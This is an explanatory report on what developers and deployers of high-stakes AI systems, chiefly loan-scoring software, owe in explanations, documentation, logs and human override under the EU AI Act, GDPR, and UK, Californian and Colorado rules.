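# Explaining AI Decisions and Documenting Human Override: What Developers Owe in High-Stakes Systems

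## Who must explain and document what, and to whom

Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or a benefit. Many of these systems learn from past cases, and the people who build them often cannot tell from the finished model alone why it scored one person above another. Lawmakers have responded by requiring the companies that build these systems to make their decisions explainable and to document how a person can override them. A person overrides a system by replacing its output with their own decision, ignoring the output, reversing its effects or stopping the system.

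The demands apply to high-stakes systems, meaning those whose output can change someone's rights, safety, income or access to essential services. Credit scoring is a standard example.

### A refused loan

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. A bank turns her down. Suppose the bank bought its scoring software from a specialist company. The software uses her application to estimate how likely she is to repay, and the result falls below the bank's cut-off. A loan officer, whose job includes checking the software's results, lets the refusal stand.

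The specialist company is the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. The loan officer is the overseer, whom the bank has assigned to watch and correct the system. The applicant is the affected person.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, describes a real case in which one firm made the decision and another did the calculation. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of her credit standing, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost 10 euros a month, and her credit score was in fact good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

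The bank's staff did not train the model, so the developer needs to tell them what it is for, how accurate it is, for whom it works badly and what a given score means. If the developer tested it only on salaried borrowers, a bank with many self-employed customers needs to know that before it refuses anyone a loan. Article 13 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires the developer to put such information in the instructions for use, along with the measures for human oversight (European Commission, online edition). The developer must also keep a fuller file, the technical documentation, to show regulators that the system meets the law. The Act's requirements for systems of this kind apply from 2 December 2027 (Günther and colleagues). Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, treat the file, the instructions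 and the explanation owed to the affected person as separate duties.

To decide whether to refuse a particular applicant, a loan officer needs the applicant's score, the data behind it and some indication of what lowered it, because general accuracy figures don't settle an individual case. The officer also needs permission and time to disagree with the system. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, the bank must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, is more practical. It calls for plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasoning behind each decision under review, a maximum workload per shift, and a task description that explicitly includes overriding.

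The applicant deals only with the bank, so she looks to it for an explanation, but the bank can pass on only the information it has. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers supply, with each explanation, a statement of what a reader may and may not conclude from it, and that deployers use this material to explain decisions to the people affected. But Jankov and Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Company logs tend to record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds. If the developer updates the model in June and the applicant complains in September about a refusal in May, the bank may be unable to work out which version scored her.

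Some information also has to go back up the chain. The applicant may be the only person who knows that the bank's figure for her balance is out of date, and the developer may be the only one who can fix a fault that loan officers keep running into.

### Four accounts of the same refusal

People use the word "explanation" for several things that the bank could provide separately. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation governs its system, from outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in one case. The loan example needs a slightly finer division.

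The bank could give the applicant a general description of the system, explaining that the software estimates the likelihood of repayment from application and account data, that the developer tested it on past loans, and that an officer can review the results. Even if this description were true and complete, she would not learn from it whether her savings affected the decision.

The bank could instead disclose the decision criteria, meaning the factors the system uses and how they count towards its output. Suppose income carries half the weight, and account balance and credit history share the rest. Knowing this, the customer may still draw the wrong conclusion about her own case. In an example from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), a model gives income 50% of the weight overall, but a particular person's credit history decides the result.

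An individual explanation describes why one decision came out as it did. In the example from Günther and colleagues, the bank tells the applicant that her balance is too low and suggests that she raise it to $14,000 before reapplying. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. It is specific to her and reveals very little about the criteria. She will probably assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money and is 34. Either assumption could be wrong if the model is complicated.

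Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as giving the reasons why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. The loan officer could write that, under the bank's lending rules, the repayments would take up too much of the applicant's income. That might be a sound reason for refusing her, even if the model had lowered her score for a different reason.

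Górski thinks a bank should give the applicant a justification instead of a list of mathematical weights. People expect a judge to give the facts, the applicable rules and an argument connecting them, not a record of firing neurons, and Górski thinks a bank should do the same. This seems right about what a customer can use, but a justification cannot simply replace a technical explanation, because a bank can write a respectable justification after the event for a refusal that was really based on the applicant's age. Górski grants that a technical explanation can reveal such reliance on age, and that the applicant could then use it in legal proceedings.

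Nor does a correct explanation make the decision correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make this precise by separating three decisions that are easy to run together:

- The *normatively correct* decision follows the bank's own principle of lending to people who will repay. It is to lend if this applicant would in fact repay.
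- The *epistemically correct* decision allows for the fact that nobody can see the future. It is to lend if *p(x)*, the true probability of repayment for someone with her characteristics *x*, exceeds a threshold *τ* that the bank has chosen.
- The *actual* decision uses the model's estimate of that probability and whatever data the bank holds about her, either of which may be wrong.

In an invented example, a bank lends when its model returns a score above *τ* = 0.90. The bank's records show an applicant's balance as $4,000 because a clerk failed to enter a $10,000 deposit. The model returns 0.86, so the bank refuses the loan. "Your balance is too low" accurately describes what the model did, but with the correct balance it would have returned 0.93 and she would have received the loan.

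Freiesleben and colleagues think the bank should reverse itself by its own standards on any of three grounds: the data was wrong, a different model with equally good support would have approved her, or the bank neglected decisive evidence outside the model's inputs, perhaps a signed contract for a much better-paid job. They deliberately leave aside whether the bank's principles are fair, so a decision can pass all their tests and still be objectionable. The normatively correct decision also poses a practical problem, because once the bank has refused her, it will never find out whether she would have repaid that loan.

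### Who uses an explanation, and for what

Computer scientists often use "explanation" to mean a technical account of an algorithm. According to Sovrano and colleagues, the law treats explanations as tools for accountability, human control and respect for human rights. In practice, that means using them to correct errors, let people challenge decisions and hold someone answerable, and each use has a different reader.

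Correcting errors is mainly the overseer's job. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system that scores payments using 87 input features. The analysts who review flagged payments need understandable reasons at the level of those features so that they can override the system quickly and accurately. The developer's engineers look for repeated errors, such as a cluster of false alarms around one type of merchant.

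The affected person is the one who may need to challenge a decision, and whether the bank's explanation helps them do so depends on what it presupposes. A bank that advises an applicant to save another $10,000 is assuming that the refusal was right and offering a way to get a different answer next time, which researchers call recourse. An applicant who thinks the refusal was wrong needs the data the bank used, the rule it applied and the name of someone with the power to change the result. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a record of a decision must preserve, states that a person cannot contest a rule, an input or an authority that nobody recorded. Scholars broadly agree that people should be able to contest these decisions, but they have written much less about what an explanation must contain to make that possible, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*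 (2026).

Regulators, auditors and courts want to know who is answerable. In the fraud case, compliance officers and regulators need tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct any blocking decision long after it was made. Often they will also need to look beyond individual decisions. For example, to check whether a scoring model rejects young applicants more often than older ones with the same finances, an auditor needs records of many decisions and the developer's technical documentation.

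Górski concludes that no single explanation can suit all of these readers, which seems right. An auditor wants a log of 87 features per payment, but most customers would find it useless.

### Approving decisions and supervising a system

"Human oversight" can mean two different jobs for the loan officer. In one, the software cannot refuse anyone until the officer confirms the refusal. In the other, the software issues refusals by itself while the officer monitors them and can withdraw them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the officer who must confirm to a gate and the officer who can intervene to a switch. The more common terms are "human in the loop" for approving and "human on the loop" for supervising.

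If the officer does nothing, no decision is issued where the officer must approve it, but the refusal goes ahead where the officer supervises. A bank that gives its officer ten minutes to object before the letter leaves is therefore using supervision, even if it may feel like approval. An officer who reviews the logs every Friday is too late to stop Tuesday's refusal, but can improve how the system treats next week's applicants.

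According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve every case is not clearly safer than having one supervise the system. Approval degrades into rubber-stamping when cases come fast, while supervision depends on vigilance, which fades. Baum and Laux argue that an officer who clicks "approve" without judging the case is not overseeing the system, and that a well-prepared supervisor may protect applicants better. They add that one person often does both jobs. That officer is then checking a process they are part of, so Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions.

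Either job exposes the officer to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) list tiredness, workload, training and screen design among its likely causes. Developers control only some of these causes, but the AI Act obliges them to help overseers stay aware of the bias.

### The assumption behind the duties

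All these duties assume that people will understand a system if it is documented, and that they can correct it if they understand it. This reasoning is fairly plain in Article 14, in the European Commission's edition, which requires the developer to supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and decide to disregard, override or reverse that output. In the bank's case, the developer would write in the instructions that scores are unreliable for people whose income has recently changed, and the bank would train its officer on the point. The officer would then notice that the applicant started a new job in March, look at her payslips and approve the loan.

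Any of these links may fail. The officer may never have seen the warning, may not recognise the case because the warning was too general, or may understand exactly what has gone wrong and do nothing. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including the belief that operators have the authority to decide, which is flawed because they may hold back for fear of the consequences if the system later proves to have been right. In its later checklist, the EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should be fixed before it goes into production, rather than relying on override to correct it.

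Overriding a decision does not necessarily correct it. An officer who reverses good and bad refusals at the same rate is using the power to override, but may not be improving the bank's decisions.

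## Which systems the duties cover

The duties apply only to some systems, and the test for coverage varies by law. The EU's AI Act classifies a system by the purpose for which its developer supplies it. Under EU data protection law and California's rules, coverage depends on whether a person really made the decision. Under Colorado's new Act, it depends on how much the system's output affected the result.

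Three versions of the loan system show how much this matters. In the first, the software refuses applicants by itself. In the second, it produces a score and a loan officer decides, but follows the score nearly every time. In the third, it condenses a 60-page application file to a single page for the officer to read, without scoring the application.

### What the system is for

The AI Act calls high-stakes systems "high-risk". A system can qualify as a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also qualify through a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count. For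 credit, the annex lists systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go through the list use by use. They classify scoring someone for a mortgage as high-risk, but not for a holiday loan or a premium credit card, because the Commission does not regard those as essential services. It does regard telecommunications as essential, so the Act would cover an AI credit check like the one in the Austrian phone case, even when the firm that uses the score did not calculate it. A tool that sets interest rates falls outside the credit entry unless it also assesses creditworthiness as part of the same process.

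Article 6(3) lets a developer exempt a system that has a listed use but does little. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect departures from past decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
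- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The developer decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. It can never use the exemption for a system that profiles people, as credit scoring does. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate such things as a person's finances, health or reliability.

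Adding a loan officer therefore does not change the scoring system's classification. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the system has a listed use. A person's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a developer cannot avoid the classification by promising it.

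The summarising tool has a better chance of exemption. The draft's closest example is a tool that condenses medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission would exempt that tool because it only summarises and the official must still review the relevant information in the reports. A developer could lose the exemption by having the tool rank documents, mark some as less useful or recommend a result. Feeding the summary into a scoring model could also end the exemption, because the draft treats components that jointly shape a decision as one system.

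Banks can also use general-purpose chatbots on loan files. A developer's terms of service may forbid this, but the European Commission considers such a clause insufficient if the developer's examples or marketing promote high-risk uses. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this approach "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules. A bank that repurposes a general-purpose chatbot to assess credit may itself take on the developer's duties.

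The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, takes an approach similar to the EU's. It defines "high-impact" AI by listing areas, such as hiring and loan screening, in which a system may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Companies must check whether their systems qualify and can ask the science ministry for confirmation.

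Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades systems by their impact. It binds federal departments, so it does not apply to private banks, and it covers systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them. A department answers a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, from minor and easily reversible effects to severe and irreversible ones. At the upper two levels, a person must make the final decision.

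### Whether a person really decided

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or made with the person's explicit consent. If "solely" is read literally, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every automated refusal without reviewing it.

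The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines first adopted in 2017. They said human oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture", and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles with no actual influence on the result, the decision still falls under Article 22. The officer who nearly always follows the score may or may not be such an employee. Either way, the Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

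The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The UK now permits most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

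California's rules apply to "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business falls outside the rules if its reviewer understands what the output means and how to use it, considers it along with any other relevant information, and has the power to decide differently as a result. A reviewer who agrees with the system 98% of the time could still meet these conditions.

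The rules will not apply to many lenders. They cover only businesses above certain size or data-trading thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. California's privacy law also exempts personal data subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy statute, and this exemption excludes much ordinary bank lending.

### How far the output mattered

Colorado passed a broad AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024 but never put it into effect. The state first postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which repeals and replaces it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new Act is much narrower, dropping the general duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk-management programmes and the impact assessments to concentrate on disclosure.

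The new Act covers ADMT that "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. The output must be more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a tool that only guides or assists a decision can qualify.

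The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered the public two alternative standards in August for deciding when a factor is *de minimis*. Under Standard 1, a factor was *de minimis* only if its impact was trifling or incidental, and it did not become so just because other factors weighed more. Under Standard 2, a factor was *de minimis* if it was not substantial, and it might not be substantial if independent factors played a significantly larger role. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant mainly because of her missed payments and, to a lesser extent, because of a low score. Standard 1 would cover the score, but Standard 2 might not.

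Both versions presumed that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the system scored or ranked a person, the decision-maker saw the output, and the decision matched it. The deployer could rebut this presumption by showing otherwise. The law firm Fisher Phillips gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it.

The versions differed in what a deployer could offer as a rebuttal. Standard 1 expressly listed an independent judgement that the decision-maker had recorded before seeing the output. Standard 2 listed an independent review, by someone with the authority and knowledge to decide, of other substantial information that supported the outcome. Standard 2 has a real weakness, given what is known about automation bias. An officer who looked at the score first, then read the file and agreed, could meet it even if the score had influenced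 how they read the file.

According to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a U.S. Chamber of Commerce submission, the department chose Standard 2 for its interim draft of 6 October. The Attorney General adopted the final rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) writes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that, under the final rules, a score is still presumed to have influenced the decision once the deployer has reviewed it. An employer can rebut this presumption with evidence of what else the reviewer looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree.

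### Three loan systems compared

The table assumes that the lender is large enough for California's rules and that no sector exemption applies.

| Test | Software refuses by itself | Officer nearly always follows the score | Tool only summarises the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In scope | In scope | Probably exempt, if the officer must still review the relevant information in the file |
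| GDPR, Article 22 | In scope | In scope if the officer has no real influence, or if the lender draws strongly on the score | Out of scope if the officer really decides |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | In scope | In scope unless the officer's involvement is meaningful | Out of scope if the officer's involvement is meaningful |
| Colorado | In scope | Presumed in scope, but the lender can rebut this | Excluded |
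| California | In scope | Out of scope if the officer meets all three conditions | Out of scope if the officer meets all three conditions |

The tests differ most when a lender's trained officer reads the files and follows the software's score. The EU's AI Act covers the system whatever the officer does. In Colorado, the lender has to produce evidence that the officer's review was independent. In California, the same review takes the system out of the state's rules altogether.

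The two sets of rules give lenders different incentives. In California, a lender that pays for careful human review is exempt from the ADMT duties, which is reasonable if the review is as good in practice as it is on paper. Under the AI Act, the same lender would have to provide careful review and meet the other duties as well. The EU approach is harder to game, but having an excellent loan officer does not reduce a lender's duties.

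All five tests are lenient towards the summarising tool, perhaps too lenient. Colorado's Act excludes tools used solely to summarise or present information for human review, and the EU exemption assumes that the officer will review the underlying information. But an officer with ten minutes per application may well read only the summary. If it omits the applicant's new job, the tool may have determined the outcome.

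The laws also differ on pricing. Suppose the lender approves the loan, but at a much higher interest rate. California's rules would not apply because, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, they cover only the provision or denial of a service. Colorado's Act would apply if the rate was reasonably likely to materially limit the applicant's access to credit.

### The argument over where to draw the line

Business groups fear that Colorado's Act will cover routine software. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wanted a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act when a person "retains full decision authority". SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked for a test based on human involvement and a stronger version of Standard 2. It also argued that a system that only picks out cases for human review does not materially influence them.

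Relying on authority alone is a problem because an officer can have it and never use it. The European guidelines of 2017 required both authority and actual influence.

Crenshaw's better objection is that the presumption in the interim draft confused correlation with causation. A reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds would still trigger it. This is a fair point about agreement rates in general. If 90 of every 100 loan applications are easy, and an officer who never sees the model's score agrees with it on all of those and on half of the other ten, the two will agree 95% of the time even though the score had no influence on the officer. But the bank can keep records of how its officers reach their decisions, and the applicant has no way of finding out, so it seems reasonable to make the bank produce the evidence.

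Critics on the other side think the rules have too many loopholes. In October, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay told Colorado that deployers could use provisions in the draft to evade responsibility. The Act itself gives sixteen examples of technologies that are not ADMT, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It also excludes fraud prevention, among other things, from the definition of a consequential decision, according to Davis Polk.

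The exclusion for fraud prevention is hard to defend in full. Lenders have good reasons not to tell fraudsters how they catch them, but honest applicants can trigger fraud alerts too. The AI Act's credit entry has a similar exception, and the European Commission would apply it even when the lender then uses the fraud tool's output to assess creditworthiness, as long as the tool's main purpose is to detect fraud. If the software marks an applicant's genuine payslip as forged, she could therefore be refused a loan without the protections that either Act gives someone with a low credit score.

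The Commission takes the opposite view on public benefits. Its draft classifies a tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, even though an official then takes over, because the flag can delay or stop a payment. The same reasoning seems to apply to a loan.

### When the duties start

California's ADMT duties and Colorado's Act both take effect on 1 January 2027.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU's high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that developers could follow to show compliance. The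 bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Even after December 2027, the Act will not cover every loan-scoring system. Article 111 exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's May draft gave that date as 2 August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private bank that keeps its old scoring software largely unchanged could stay outside the high-risk rules for much longer.

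## Legal texts: what developers must tell the organisations that use their systems

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to a loan-scoring system, its developer must write technical documentation for regulators, give the bank instructions for use, and build the system so that it can keep logs. Colorado's Act concentrates on what the developer must tell the bank. Both laws set fairly strict requirements for describing a system's purpose and limits, but looser ones for explaining its outputs.

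### The file for regulators

In the European Commission's edition, Article 11 requires the developer to finish the technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products before sale. Under Article 43, developers of credit-scoring systems check their own compliance without a notified body, so their documentation may well go unread outside the company unless an authority asks for it.

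The contents appear in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. For the loan scorer, the developer would have to record:

- the system's purpose and version, and what the bank's staff see on screen;
- how the developer built it, including any pre-trained models it took from other companies;
- its general logic, what it optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters";
- where the training data came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it;
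- tests of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory effects, with dated and signed reports;
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk;
- an assessment of the human oversight the system needs, and of the technical measures that would help deployers interpret its outputs;
- changes over the system's lifetime, and a plan for monitoring it after sale.

Smaller companies may give the same information in a simplified form, which the European Commission has to draw up.

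This file contains the fullest account of the decision criteria that the Act requires, but neither Article 11 nor Article 13 gives the bank a right to see it. The bank gets only the instructions for use, which are one part of the file the regulator gets.

The difference could matter when a system is less accurate for some groups. Annex IV requires the file to give the system's accuracy for each specific group the deployer will use it on, but Article 13 requires the instructions to cover group performance only "when appropriate". A regulator could therefore learn from the file that the software works badly for self-employed borrowers while the bank remained unaware. The developer would struggle to defend the omission, though, because Article 13 separately requires it to disclose known circumstances that may affect accuracy.

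### The instructions for the bank

Article 13, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. Recital 72, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers* covers, adds that developers should consider what their customers are likely to know and, where appropriate, give examples of the system's limits and of uses to avoid. Recitals guide interpretation but are not legally binding on their own.

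In every case, the developer must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any known circumstances in which using it, including through foreseeable misuse, could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The developer must also describe the oversight measures, the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance.

Other items are conditional:

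| What the instructions must contain | Condition |
|---|---|
| The system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "where applicable" |
| Information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "where applicable" |
| Performance for specific people or groups | "when appropriate" |
| Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the training and test data | "when appropriate" |
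| How deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs | "where relevant" |

This table contains both items that deal directly with explanation. Read narrowly, they require a developer to describe an explanation function if the system has one, but not to build one. A broader reading is based on the article's first paragraph, which requires every high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output".

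The broader reading seems right on interpretation, because the instructions must also describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, and "where applicable" does not qualify that requirement. But interpreting a score is different from explaining it. A developer could tell the bank that about 86 in 100 applicants with a score of 0.86 went on to repay, and the loan officer would then know what the score means but not why this applicant received it.

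The rest of the first paragraph doesn't clearly close the gap either. It requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", enough for the developer and deployer to meet their obligations in one section of the Act. That section includes the bank's duties to supervise and monitor the system, but the affected person's right to an explanation is in a different chapter. A developer could therefore argue that this right does not determine how transparent the system must be.

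Such flexible wording is defensible because the Act covers high-risk systems that use many different techniques for many different purposes. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper from a European regulatory think tank, describes this broad scope as a central difficulty in applying the Act. A list of the three inputs that lowered a score most might suit a loan officer, but it would mean little to someone checking whether two fingerprints match. The drawback of this flexibility is that the developer is the first to judge what is appropriate for its own product.

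Engineers have begun to connect their methods to these items. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* treats explanation techniques as a direct source of the information about outputs that Article 13 calls for. Article 13 names no technique and sets no standard for how faithfully an explanation must reflect the model.

### Logs and the unfinished standards

Suppose again that an applicant complains in September about a refusal in May. To investigate, the bank would want the model version, the data it used, the score and the cut-off, but Article 12 may not guarantee any of these.

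The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* says the logs should help identify risks or substantial modifications, help the developer monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. It does not list answering individual complaints as a purpose. The article sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Those logs must include the times of use, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The article has no such list for credit scoring, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

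European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. Under their draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, the developer would choose a level of traceability based on the harm the system might cause, according to the sample text in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*. If the harm would be irreversible, the logs would have to be kept until the harm can be identified and its cause traced.

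The draft defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the developer to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This should help establish which version scored the applicant in May. The definition does not cover a bank or an applicant who wants to know why the score was low, although the draft has a section on events that help deployers monitor the system.

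A developer that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply unless the authorities prove otherwise, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The draft standard on logging went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026 and is due to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk rules begin to apply. The Commission must still review the standard before listing it.

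To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the standards bodies responsible, decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the comment stage goes well, and to deal with the comments in the next version. Developers would get the standard sooner, but the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

The transparency standard is harder to identify because several online listings of the series, *AI trustworthiness framework*, disagree about what each part covers. DIN, the German standards institute, lists prEN 18229-2 as a standard on accuracy and robustness, in a project that began in May 2025. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed standards initiative, lists it as the transparency standard. In March 2026 Serbia's institute, ISS, still listed transparency in Part 3 together with human oversight, but the draft of Part 3 that DIN published in August covers only human oversight. The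 committee appears to have moved transparency into Part 2. StandICT.eu describes that part's scope only in general terms, so developers have less guidance on what "sufficiently transparent" means than on how to design a log.

### What Colorado's developers must hand over

Colorado's duties apply when a developer intends or markets its system for consequential decisions, or knows that customers are using it for them as intended. The developer must then give each deployer five things, which Davis Polk summarises as follows:

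- a general statement of intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train the system;
- its known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which nobody should use it;
- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and meaningful human review;
- any information the deployer needs to comply with its own duties.

The developer must also tell deployers about material changes and keep compliance records, including system versions and change logs, for at least three years. In the September complaint, those records should show what changed in the June update, if the bank recorded which version it was using in May.

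Rule 5 of the Colorado Department of Law's 11 August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, stated that a developer "must" describe the types of decision for which its system is and is not suitable, and "must" describe the training data in enough detail for deployers to understand it. But it said only that a developer "should" include instructions, "as appropriate", for finding the reasoning and primary factors behind an output that materially influenced a decision.

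The final rules of November are what count, and a developer should not assume that Rules 4 and 5 survived unchanged from August.

Rule 5 says only "should", but the fifth duty arguably makes its recommendation mandatory, because the Act requires developers to supply whatever deployers need to comply. Under the August draft, a bank that refused an applicant had to give her the principal reasons and could not simply cite its internal standards or policies. It would have had trouble naming those reasons without some way of finding out what lowered her score.

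However, the August draft required the bank to pass on some details about the system, including its version number and data sources, only "to the extent" that the developer had supplied the necessary information. This was a weakness, because a developer that supplied nothing could leave the applicant with less information without putting the bank in breach.

By contrast, the October draft presumed that a deployer knows the source of any information a vendor uses on its behalf, according to Crenshaw. He considers this unworkable for companies with complicated supply chains. He may be right about the burden, particularly where a data broker has bought its records from other brokers. But the presumption would also give banks a strong reason to demand a list of sources before signing a contract, when they have the most bargaining power.

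The August draft required disclosures to give deployers a "meaningful understanding and accurate expectations" of limitations and risks, but it did not require error rates or results for particular groups. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the Attorney General was still asking when the draft appeared whether the rules should specify how developers disclose known limitations.

The Act's liability rules may do more than this wording to get developers to write down their systems' limitations. If a decision is unlawfully discriminatory under the state's other laws, the developer and deployer share liability according to fault. The developer is responsible for harm from uses it intended or marketed, and the deployer for its own acts, including using the system in unintended ways. Contract terms that shift this liability are void. A developer that writes "do not use for self-employed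 applicants" therefore has a better defence if a bank ignores the warning.

The same incentive could produce bad documents. A cautious lawyer might advise the developer to warn against so many uses that the bank could hardly use the product. The loan officer could not tell which warnings were based on test results and which were there to protect the developer.

A bank that receives poor instructions cannot sue under the Act, because only the Attorney General can enforce it. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups at the 26 October hearing asked for changes to the rules and objected to the short time to comply. The final rules came out six weeks before the Act takes effect. Crenshaw had asked for at least twelve months, and pointed out that the department's promise to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations"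 is not binding.

### Systems built on another company's model

The developer of the loan scorer might license a language model from another company to read payslips. If the model misreads handwritten ones, the bank needs to know, but it has no contract with the company that made the model.

Article 25 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The developer then uses this information to write one set of instructions for the bank. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that supply chains are often much more complex and changeable than the roles defined in the Act suggest.

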